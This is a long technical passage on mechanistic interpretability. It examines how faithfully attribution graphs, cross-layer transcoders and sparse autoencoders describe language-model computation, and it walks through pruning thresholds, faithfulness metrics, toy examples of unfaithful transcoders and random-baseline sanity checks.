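Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of it. They then keep the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They describe these thresholds as arbitrary. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses 80% for features and 95% for edges.

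The cost shows up if you count the discarded nodes as errors and compute the scores again. Here is one prompt, in which the model has to finish the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group":

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The diagram published in a paper simplifies the explanation further. To draw it, researchers merge similar features into groups called supernodes and show only the interesting ones. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem".

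*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) gives scores for a public, hand-annotated diagram of how Gemma 2 2B completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The diagram has 21 features in five named groups, with a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. Less than a third of the influence from prompt to answer runs through the diagram, even though the explanation it suggests (Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin) seems complete. The paper's automatic method puts 458 features into eight groups and raises completeness to 0.83 and the replacement score to 0.53.

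Still, the small diagram can be right despite a low score. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 states, suppressed each state's features and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The answer changed to Austin for 38 states with the hand-picked features and for 40 with their own, much larger set.

### What a good score can hide

Influence measures how much a node contributes, which can differ from how much it affects the choice between two answers. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The graphs, built from per-layer transcoders, contain features for "accountant" that are active before the article appears. Only a modest share of the total influence passes through such features. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the rest comes from features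 that promote both "a" and "an". Yet when they switched off the features for the planned word, the models got worse at predicting "an". Similarly, an error node with a small share of the influence could determine which answer the model gives.

Freezing attention can also hide how a model chose its answer. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The resulting graph shows that the model answers "B" because of a feature that fires on text following the label "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct, because this information acts through the attention weights, which the graph treats as fixed. The omission need not involve any error nodes, so the graph's scores could still be excellent. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many cases where this makes their graphs essentially useless.

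Neither score measures whether the labels that people give to features are correct. Two-digit addition allows an unusually strict check of labels, because researchers can chart a feature's activity on all 10,000 problems. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled several features by relying on example texts alone. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expect labels for vaguer subjects, such as kinds of refusal, to be less accurate.

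### When the errors take over

Sometimes error nodes leave almost no interpretable features in part of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write an office macro that searches for passwords, using scrambled letters and erratic capitals in the request. The model refused. The graph contains refusal features, active where the reply begins, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so we cannot trace the refusal back to whatever in the request triggered it.

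Ameisen and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the text looks nothing like most of the CLT's training data. That is probably right, but it is inconvenient, since people who try to get around a model's safeguards write strange prompts on purpose, and an explanation would be especially useful for those prompts.

### Circuits built from sparse autoencoders

Before attribution graphs, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) built similar diagrams from SAEs. The method keeps the original attention layers and MLPs and rewrites the activations between them as features plus an error, so the output again stays the same.

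One of its test cases is subject–verb agreement. After "The pilots that the nurse admires", a model should prefer "fly" to "flies". To find out which nodes matter, the method compares this prompt with one that begins "The pilot". A node's effect is the change in the model's preference when that node alone takes its value from the other prompt. Running the model again for every node would take too long, so the method estimates the effect from gradients. The nodes with the largest effects, averaged over many such pairs, form the circuit. As in an attribution graph, error nodes have no label, but here they can have incoming edges because an SAE's error changes when the activation changes.

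To score a circuit C, the method uses a faithfulness measure:

F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. m(M) is its value in the full model, m(C) is its value when every node outside the circuit is fixed at its average over the dataset, and m(∅) is its value when all nodes are fixed this way. If m is 5 for the full model, 4 for the circuit and 1 for the empty circuit, faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4.

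*Sparse Feature Circuits* reports that fewer than 100 nodes account for most of the performance, but the measurement starts at layer 2, so it doesn't test the circuit in the earliest layers. Some of the nodes are also errors. An error node is a whole vector (2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B), so counting it as one node alongside single features understates the circuit's size. For this reason, *Sparse Feature Circuits* also gives results with the error nodes removed. *RelP* (2025), which selects nodes with a modified gradient, repeats the test and also finds that removing the errors on the residual stream severely damages performance, while removing those on MLP and attention outputs does less harm.

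This agrees with the larger rise in loss that *Gemma Scope* found for SAEs on the residual stream. When the errors are left out there, the few active features have to carry everything the network has computed so far.

### An average that hid two groups

A small team reran the agreement test on Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope SAEs and examined faithfulness for each prompt. In their preliminary results, one circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.833, but many individual scores were far outside the range from 0 to 1. This can happen because faithfulness subtracts the empty circuit's score from both the circuit's score and the full model's, then divides the first difference by the second, which can be very small. If the full model scores 0.6, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 1.5, faithfulness is 10.

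The team then kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model clearly preferred the right verb, with m(M) above 4. Mean faithfulness fell to 0.526, but few prompts scored near that mean. The circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. The team chose its nodes with a less compute-intensive approximation than the original work had used, so the published circuits may not behave this way. Still, a mean faithfulness score can be misleading when it is reported without the spread.

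On the filtered prompts, removing the residual-stream errors at the last token in all but the final two layers reduced faithfulness to 0.13. This suggests that the errors contain something important, but it doesn't show what that is.

The team guessed that the cause was cross-layer superposition. The network might build up a property such as "the subject is plural" over several layers and complete it at around layer 18, and the SAEs at earlier layers would miss the unfinished pieces. If so, restoring the finished features to their original values should recover the lost faithfulness. Doing this for the 25 or so most important features at layers 18 and 19 did raise faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85.

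This is consistent with the guess, but the errors might just as well contain ordinary features that the SAEs never learned and that the features at layers 18 and 19 depend on. The team acknowledged this. The repair was also incomplete.

A reader of the results suggested that the later layers may fail without the errors only because the SAE's reconstruction is unlike any activation they normally receive. The errors would then keep the activations realistic but carry no information about the subject. The reader proposed restoring the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately to see which one matters. The team replied that replacing only the error nodes with those from the paired prompt shifted the model towards the other verb form, which shouldn't happen if the errors carry nothing specific to the prompt. The reader agreed that this weakens the objection, though both effects could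 be present. Nobody in the exchange had run the experiment that would separate the two effects.

### Does the circuit belong to the task?

An attribution graph explains one prompt, but people are inclined to read it as an explanation of a whole task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests whether circuits support that reading by checking whether the same units appear across examples of a task (consistency) and whether removing a task's circuit hurts performance on that task more than on others (specificity). Most of the work uses circuits made of neurons or of whole attention heads and MLPs, but Li and Subramani repeated it with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B.

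For each of 1,000 examples per task, the study took the top 10% of the features that differed between the prompt and an altered version of it. A task's circuit consists of the features that appear in at least half of these sets. The study also measured what share of each example's set is in the task's circuit. The table gives averages over six tasks, which include addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit minus the average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit, both as percentages of the original accuracy.

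| Circuit made of | Share covered | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | over 90% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Feature circuits behave much like neuron circuits, although they are about a tenth of the size (226 features on average, against 2,242 neurons). They are more consistent, but mostly because of the addition task, where the task circuit covers 41% of an example's features and only 4% of its neurons. On every task, most of the features and neurons that matter for one example are absent from the task's circuit.

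Feature splitting is a plausible cause, since a dictionary with many narrow features would use different ones on different examples. But when Li and Subramani tried SAEs four times as wide on three of the tasks, the share covered stayed the same on two and fell slightly on addition. They didn't test cross-layer transcoders, whose features might recur more often.

The method of choosing nodes also affects which circuit is found. Li and Subramani used two methods, one of them RelP. For circuits of attention heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (shared units divided by all units in either circuit). This was lower than the overlap of 0.56 between circuits that the method other than RelP found for two different tasks.

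In all the feature experiments, Li and Subramani held the SAE errors fixed at their original values, so removing a circuit removed only what the features contributed. At layer 22 the errors made up 53% of the variance on these prompts, so they could still have carried a lot of information about the answer.

In one task, the model reads a sentence about two people and has to name the one who receives something. Removing the 256 features shared across examples left its accuracy at 100%. But removing each example's own top 10% of features cut the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Both tests left the errors in place, so the errors alone can't have been enough to produce the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name change from one example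 to the next. A circuit built only from shared features can therefore miss the ones that determine the answer.

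## When a replacement gives the right output by a different mechanism

An attribution graph is built from a transcoder's features, so even a graph with no error nodes would describe the transcoder's steps, which may differ from the network's.

The MLP that detects questions in French computes ReLU(F + Q − 1.5), where F is 1 if the text is French and Q is 1 if it is a question. If accented letters appear in every French passage of the transcoder's training data and nowhere else, a feature that computes ReLU(A + Q − 1.5), where A is 1 if the text has accents, matches the MLP exactly on that data. But on a French question typed without accents, the MLP outputs 0.5 and the transcoder outputs 0. Ameisen and colleagues likewise warn that a CLT with zero error on its training data could still have learned a fundamentally different function and fail on other inputs. Even a transcoder that matched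 the MLP on every possible input could use a different mechanism, because different algorithms can compute the same function, as sorting algorithms do.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) traces the problem to the switch from SAEs to transcoders. If an SAE's features are readable and add up to the activation, they validly describe what it contains, though they may be a poor basis for following the computation. A transcoder is meant to describe the computation itself, and it can get the computation wrong even when its features are readable and its error is low.

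A per-layer transcoder has little room to use a different mechanism, because it has to match the true output of each layer after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory contents agree after every step are probably the same program. A CLT is less constrained, because its features can write to a late layer without reading anything that the layers in between have computed.

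Olah distinguishes mechanistic faithfulness from simplicity. A transcoder that covers a curved representation with dozens of narrow features may be accurate but tedious to study. He worries more about an unfaithful transcoder, because it leads researchers to wrong conclusions about how the model works.

### A feature for one repeated input

Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate do this exactly:

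yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each coordinate has a fixed chance of taking a random value between −1 and 1, and is otherwise 0. A transcoder trained on this data with a tanh penalty, like the one used for CLTs, recovers these features almost perfectly.

He then makes one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again, until it accounts for 5% of the data. The transcoder now learns an extra feature that adds

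p × ReLU(s(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − t)

to the output. With s = 1 and t = 2, for example, this feature has a strength of 1 on p and writes (1, 1, 1), which is the right answer. It stays off when only one of the three coordinates is active. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The layer itself treats p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something that the layer has not.

It does so because the penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. On p, the true solution uses three features, each writing a vector of length 1. With c = 1 in the tanh penalty, their total penalty is 3 × tanh(1) ≈ 2.28 times λ. The datapoint feature writes one vector of length √3, and its penalty is tanh(√3) ≈ 0.94 times λ.

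The three ordinary features then have to stay off on p, or the output would be too large. Olah found that they had rotated to do this. For example, a feature that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2) is 0 on p and 1 on (1, 0, 0), as required, but it also fires at 0.5 on (0, −1, 0), where the true feature is off. Unless other features correct this, the transcoder loses some accuracy on other inputs in order to handle p with fewer active features.

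Datapoint features of this kind need both a repeated input in the transcoder's training data and a sparsity penalty. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether the feature formed. To measure memorisation, he took how far a feature's output on p extends in the direction of p and subtracted the furthest it extends along any one of the three coordinates, counting negative results as zero. The output (1, 1, 1) scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. An ordinary feature that writes (1, 0, 0) scores zero, because 0.58 − 1 is negative.

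Web text contains many repeated passages, so both conditions are easy to meet. Language models also memorise some of these passages, and a faithful transcoder should then have features for them. We can't tell from the transcoder alone whether the language model memorised a passage or only the transcoder did.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The true layer and the transcoder both output (1, 1, 1) on p, but they respond differently to a small change in the input. If x₁ falls by 0.1, only the first output of the true layer falls, while all three outputs of the datapoint feature fall because each depends on the sum of the three inputs.

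The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes per unit of change in each input, captures this difference. For the first three coordinates at p, the two Jacobians are:

| | True layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes of y₁ with respect to x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Slopes of y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Slopes of y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah proposes adding a penalty for the difference to the training loss:

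‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians, which is 6 here. Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer would take an enormous amount of compute. Multiplying both Jacobians by the same random vector v takes little, and the squared difference between the results, averaged over many such vectors, is proportional to the full penalty.

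Comparing Jacobians would work better than comparing weights directly, because you can reorder a layer's neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing what the layer does or its Jacobian. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active neuron, made from that neuron's input and output weights, so comparing Jacobians over many inputs comes close to comparing mechanisms. It would also expose the accent feature described above without any unaccented French. On an ordinary French question, the MLP's output has a slope of 1 with respect to F and 0 with respect to A, while the transcoder's slopes are 0 and 1.

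In the absolute-value example, the penalty removed the datapoint feature. The features for the three coordinates remained slightly rotated, so the repair wasn't complete.

A transcoder can also get around an L1 penalty by using weak features with steep slopes. For example, a feature that computes ReLU(100x − 99.9) has a strength of only 0.1 at x = 1 but a slope of 100, so it changes the Jacobian a lot while adding little to the penalty. The tanh penalty discourages this, and Olah suggests also penalizing each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

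More basically, superposition makes it unclear how closely a transcoder should match the layer's Jacobian. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, activating that feature makes the layer sensitive to those other things too. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the feature and nine small ones that are side effects. A transcoder that matched it perfectly would reproduce the side effects too. Olah calls the whole note very preliminary and asks readers to hold its claims with low confidence. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures Jacobian agreement on real language models, using the networks' own neurons as the baseline.

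### A second layer that does nothing

Olah's example concerns one layer. With several layers, a replacement can also leave out a step altogether, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows with a network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The project began as a one-week research sprint. The team chose the network's weights by hand, so there is no doubt about how it works. Its first layer has four neurons:

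e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer has a single neuron that reads these four values:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

It outputs 1 only if both pairs differ. Each of the nine values has its own coordinate in the residual stream, so nothing is in superposition.

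The team trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer. It reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly using only eight first-layer features, and none of its second-layer features ever fired. Four of the eight each fired for one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four covered the cases in which one of the XORs is false.

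The CLT had turned a two-step calculation into a lookup table. A simplified version of the table, for the final answer only, has four features such as

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

which is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other fifteen. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also had no error, but they kept the two steps. Their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h.

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), setting e to zero after the first layer lowers i from 1 to 0 in the original network. In the CLT, i stays at 1 because the features that produce it have already read the inputs.

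The Boolean CLT agrees with the original on 100% of inputs but misses a step in its computation, which is a problem for studies that treat output agreement as a guarantee. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares circuits in language models of four sizes and found none of a type it calls extractive in the smallest. Its replacement model matched that network's top token 98.7% of the time, and the paper concludes that the quality of the decomposition can't explain the missing circuits. Such high agreement makes a crude failure unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a missing step like the Boolean CLT's.

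### Why skipping is cheap

The CLT's sparsity penalty depends on a feature's strength multiplied by the length of the single vector formed by concatenating everything the feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. If four separate features each write one of those vectors, their lengths add up to 4. When every strength is 1 and the penalty is proportional to length, the penalty for the single feature is therefore half the total for the four.

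The tanh function makes the difference larger. With c = 1, the sparsity penalty is about 0.96λ for the single feature and about 3.05λ for the four separate ones. TopK limits only the number of active features, so a CLT trained with it is not penalized for writing to extra layers.

This is desirable if the later layers only repeat the first one. But the penalty favours merging even when a later layer computes something new, and the reconstruction error doesn't distinguish the two cases.

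A large lookup table can still have a low sparsity penalty, because the penalty counts only the features that fire. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the real circuit would need 21 neurons, while the table would need 1,024 features, one for each way in which all ten pairs can differ. But at most one of those features would fire on any input. The size of the dictionary does limit the shortcut. A CLT with millions of features has room for many small lookup tables, though presumably not for one that covers every long calculation a language model performs.

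The team suggested several changes. The most direct is to have the penalty add up the lengths of a feature's vectors across layers, so that writing a vector of length 1 to each of four layers counts as 4. Someone who tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers, and the wider range of vector lengths made the tanh penalty harder to tune. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also make training take much less compute. In an 80-layer network, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. A feature could still skip steps within its five layers.

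### Signs of skipping in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so the team could only look for patterns that skipping would produce. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had roughly equal numbers across layers, even though the team also trained their layers together with a summed loss.

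A test on Gemma 2 2B used existing dictionaries to measure how much of the positive contribution to the top output came from features at each depth. With per-layer transcoders, the total grew steadily from the first layer to the last. With the CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers.

Both results fit the theory, but a CLT that works as intended could also produce them. If a network detects something early and then repeats it in every layer, a good CLT represents it once, at the start, and later layers need fewer features. The Gemma comparison is weakened further because different groups trained the two dictionaries.

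The most specific evidence comes from the MIT License, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the graph from the per-layer transcoders, two groups of late features support this prediction. One promotes any form of the word "sell", and the other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The graph therefore suggests that the prediction comes partly from general grammar, with memory supplying the particular verb.

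The team found no counterpart of the verb-list features in the CLT's graph. The graph had a feature for saying "sell" and another that fired on exactly the commas in this passage, and both connected mainly to features in the first two layers. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model simply looks the sentence up.

To test whether the verb-list features were real, the team had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and compared them with 20 control prompts. The features fired as expected on 11 of the verb-list prompts and none of the controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and a similar change occurred on an invented licence that the model can't have memorised. These directions therefore influence verb forms in the original network, in both memorised and new text, and the CLT's graph misses this. The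 team acknowledges that the model may still mostly retrieve the real licence from memory and that the per-layer graph may exaggerate the role of grammar. We also can't tell from one passage how often the two kinds of dictionary disagree.

### Would unfamiliar inputs expose the difference?

A reader of the early results objected that the Boolean example needed inputs on which the CLT gives a different output from the original, such as values other than 1 and −1. The reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The team agreed that this test would be useful but did not agree that it defines faithfulness. Two networks could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught at school. They would give the same output on every input, but a description of how one works would be false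 of the other.

The simplified lookup table shows that the disagreement is at least partly substantive. The table gives the same answer as the real circuit for all inputs between −1 and 1, not only for the 16 combinations. Their outputs can differ only when an input leaves that range. For example, with a = 1.1, b = −1.1 and c = d = 1, the real circuit outputs 0.2 and the table outputs 0. The trained CLT has different weights and may diverge sooner. But changing the value of e between the layers makes the table and the circuit differ even on an ordinary input.

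A replacement that gives the right output may be enough for someone who only wants to predict what a model will do. But someone who plans to edit the model at an intermediate step, or to monitor that step for signs of trouble, needs the step to exist in the model itself.

### What merging layers gains

Anthropic's researchers adopted CLTs because per-layer graphs are hard to follow. On the earlier capital-city analogy, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the CLT cut the average path length from 3.7 steps to 2.3. One path in the per-layer graph has seven steps, and every feature in it is about Copenhagen. The CLT replaces all of these features with features at layer 1.

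This saves the reader time and makes the graph less fragile. If a per-layer transcoder lacks the Copenhagen feature at one layer, nobody can trace the chain back past that layer. If each feature in a seven-step chain had a 90% chance of being in the dictionary, the chain would be complete less than half the time.

But the per-layer graph for this prompt contains more than repeated features. The Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and features for the city and the country then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT's graph doesn't contain this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues concede that if the interaction also occurs in the original network, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

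Whether merging is legitimate therefore depends on what passes between the layers. One test, suggested alongside the Boolean example, is to block what one layer passes to the next. This should weaken the result without destroying it if successive layers only strengthen the same feature, but should stop the computation if the later layer turns the earlier one's output into something new.

Comparing how well the two designs perform isn't enough to choose between them. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) put both into an image model and found that they behaved very similarly. It used CLTs for the rest of the study because, of the two, only they show how one layer contributes directly to later ones. Their ability to show this doesn't establish that the image model has such direct contributions.

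### Testing the graph against the network

Researchers can test the influences shown in a graph. If the graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, then suppressing A should weaken B and C and make the word less likely. Researchers have to run this test in the original network, with its real MLPs, because the local replacement model contains the predicted influences by construction.

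Part of the result is automatic even in the original network. With attention frozen, feature A's direct effect on feature B is the vector that A writes multiplied by B's encoder weights. Researchers use the same weights to measure how strongly B fires, so B responds nearly as predicted regardless of what the network does. Only the effects after B, once the real MLPs have reacted, provide much evidence about the network's mechanism.

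Suppressing a CLT feature is hard because it writes to several layers. If the network's layer 2 partly causes what layer 3 writes, subtracting the feature at both layers removes some of its effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating beforehand the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers and holding them fixed. The network runs normally only after that range, so the test can't show how changes in one layer of the range affect later layers in it.

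They removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, holding three layers fixed each time. The Spearman rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the actual effect of removing the first feature was 0.72. A correlation of 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly by size. This is good evidence that the graphs usually identify the important connections, but weaker evidence about mechanism, because some of these effects are the nearly automatic ones. The comparison also ignores sign, so showing an inhibiting connection as exciting would not lower the correlation.

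In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same small perturbation to the local replacement model and the original, for example by altering a feature, and recorded how the activations changed at each later layer. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, even when the replacement's movement has the best possible length. So at this point the replacement gets the size of the effect roughly right and the direction somewhat wrong. Several layers later, the direction is further off and the size can be very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalisation causes much of the error in size, since the original network recalculates its divisors after a change and the replacement doesn't.

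Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, but they did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size. So reducing reconstruction error doesn't necessarily make a replacement more faithful.

Per-layer transcoders had cosine similarities much like those of CLTs. Their squared error was lower than that of CLTs one layer after the change, but for the largest dictionaries it then grew slightly faster. If skipped steps were the main source of unfaithfulness, CLTs should do clearly worse than per-layer transcoders. The test can detect skipping in principle, since changing e in the Boolean network affects the original's next layer but not the CLT's. Skipping may be less common in real language models than the toy example suggests, or other errors may be large enough to hide it.

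Experiments on selected features often look much better than these averages. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, its graph has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, leaving the tens digit intact. Suppressing "ends in 9" instead changed it to 91. If the model were adding the remaining digit to itself, that would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the “ends in 9” experiment should then have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

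Ameisen and colleagues explain why such experiments succeed. They usually suppress whole groups of features, check only whether an effect goes in the expected direction, and choose the range of layers that produces the largest effect. They also often have to push features to negative multiples of their normal strength before the output changes. Success under these conditions supports the broad outline of an explanation, such as the two separate paths for addition, but not each connection within it.

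### An explanation of the substitute

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an explanation from a CLT explains the CLT itself, and applies to the original network only if the two are alike in the relevant way. They compare this to research on model organisms, where biologists study a convenient animal and assume that the results carry over. They say researchers often question that assumption but seldom test it.

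They also argue that a CLT counts as faithful when its outputs match the original model's, so two mechanisms with the same outputs would count as equally faithful. This criticism is unfair to Ameisen and colleagues, who measure matching outputs and matching mechanisms separately, but it does apply to anyone who relies on output agreement alone.

Šekrst and Geld themselves give the best reply, which is to intervene on the original network. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, then replaced the features for Texas with features for California. The model answered "Sacramento". The original network produced this answer, although the features came from the CLT. If the CLT had misrepresented the computation, its predictions would tend to fail in such tests. Šekrst and Geld conclude that intervention reduces the problem but doesn't remove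 it, because researchers can manipulate only the features that the CLT provides.

The Boolean network shows how much that limit can matter. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the CLT's graph has one feature that leads straight to the answer. If a researcher suppresses this feature by removing everything it writes, the intermediate values e and g disappear and the original network's answer changes from true to false. This result supports the graph, even though the graph leaves out a step. Removing e alone between the two layers would reveal the mistake, but the CLT has no feature there to remove.

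## Tests against known answers, neurons and random directions

Interventions can test only the features in a dictionary, so researchers need another way to judge whether those features are better than others that would also fit the activations.

This matters more because modern dictionaries are so large. Suppose a researcher searches a dictionary of 73,728 features for a sarcasm detector, using 100 labelled texts, half of them sarcastic. If every feature fired on a random half of the texts, about 130 features would still match the labels on at least 65 texts. Testing the best feature on new texts removes this kind of luck. But a feature with a random direction doesn't fire at random, because its value is computed from a real activation. If the network represents sarcasm at all, many random directions will correlate with it slightly, and the best of them may do well on new texts too. Its score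 would show that the activation contains the information, but not that training had found a unit the network uses.

A useful baseline has the same size and sparsity as the dictionary but lacks whatever the dictionary is supposed to have learned. If the baseline scores as well, the dictionary's score reflects the flexibility of a large dictionary.

### Data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on artificial activations built from features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each activation:

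x = b₁s₁u₁ + b₂s₂u₂ + …

Here uᵢ is the direction of feature i, sᵢ is its strength, and bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The SAEs had the correct number of features (3,200) and the correct average number of active features (20), neither of which is known for a real network.

When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in the BatchTopK SAE.

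A rough calculation shows why the wrong directions can fit this well. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any given vector has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, which accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length. Repeatedly choosing the best direction for whatever remains leaves about 0.88²⁰, or 8%, of the squared length after 20 steps. So a thorough search through a random dictionary could explain around 90% of the variance. An SAE's one-layer encoder can't search like this, but training can also adjust the SAE's directions to fit the data.

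In a second set of data, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Those percentages make the failure look somewhat worse than it is, because at these frequencies the most common 8% of the features account for about 55% of all feature appearances. An SAE that finds them has found much of what is usually present, but it has still missed most of the rare features, which are the ones people hope a large dictionary will reveal. This explanation does not apply to the test with equally common features, where the three SAEs found almost none of them.

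SAEs that fit better sometimes also recover the true features better. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four SAE types on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark whose features are correlated. With 20 active features, explained variance and average cosine similarity between true and learned directions ranked the SAEs in the same order. TopK came first (0.90 and 0.64), followed by JumpReLU (0.84 and 0.44), BatchTopK (0.80 and 0.32) and Matryoshka (0.77 and 0.31). So a higher explained variance can be a reason to prefer one SAE to another, but an explained variance of 0.8 doesn't prove that an SAE's features are right.

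### How much the artificial data resemble a language model

The long tail of rare features is realistic, but the rest of the setup is less so. Features in the main experiment occur independently, while those in text come in related groups, like dogs and labradors. The directions are also random, and the activations contain no curved representations or dense components.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. Correlations between features probably would, since they lead to absorption and merged features. But the artificial data also have unusually many active features for their number of dimensions, which makes the features harder to separate. They have one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas an SAE with an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, has one for every fourteen. Nobody knows how many properties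 a real network has active at once, so the 7 to 9% can't be used to estimate how much SAEs recover from real networks. TopK's advantage may not carry over to real activations either, since Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK was about as hard to tell from a random baseline there as the other types.

### Dictionaries held near random directions

The correct features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of baseline SAE with some weights held at or near random values. In the first, the decoder's directions stay fixed at random values and only the encoder learns. In the second, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights stay random and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

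These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, trained on 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately the best single feature identifies a concept, such as a person's profession. Guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether swapping feature strengths can make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

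In an automated interpretability test, a language model predicted when 200 features from each SAE would fire. It was right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% of the time for the one whose directions stayed near random.

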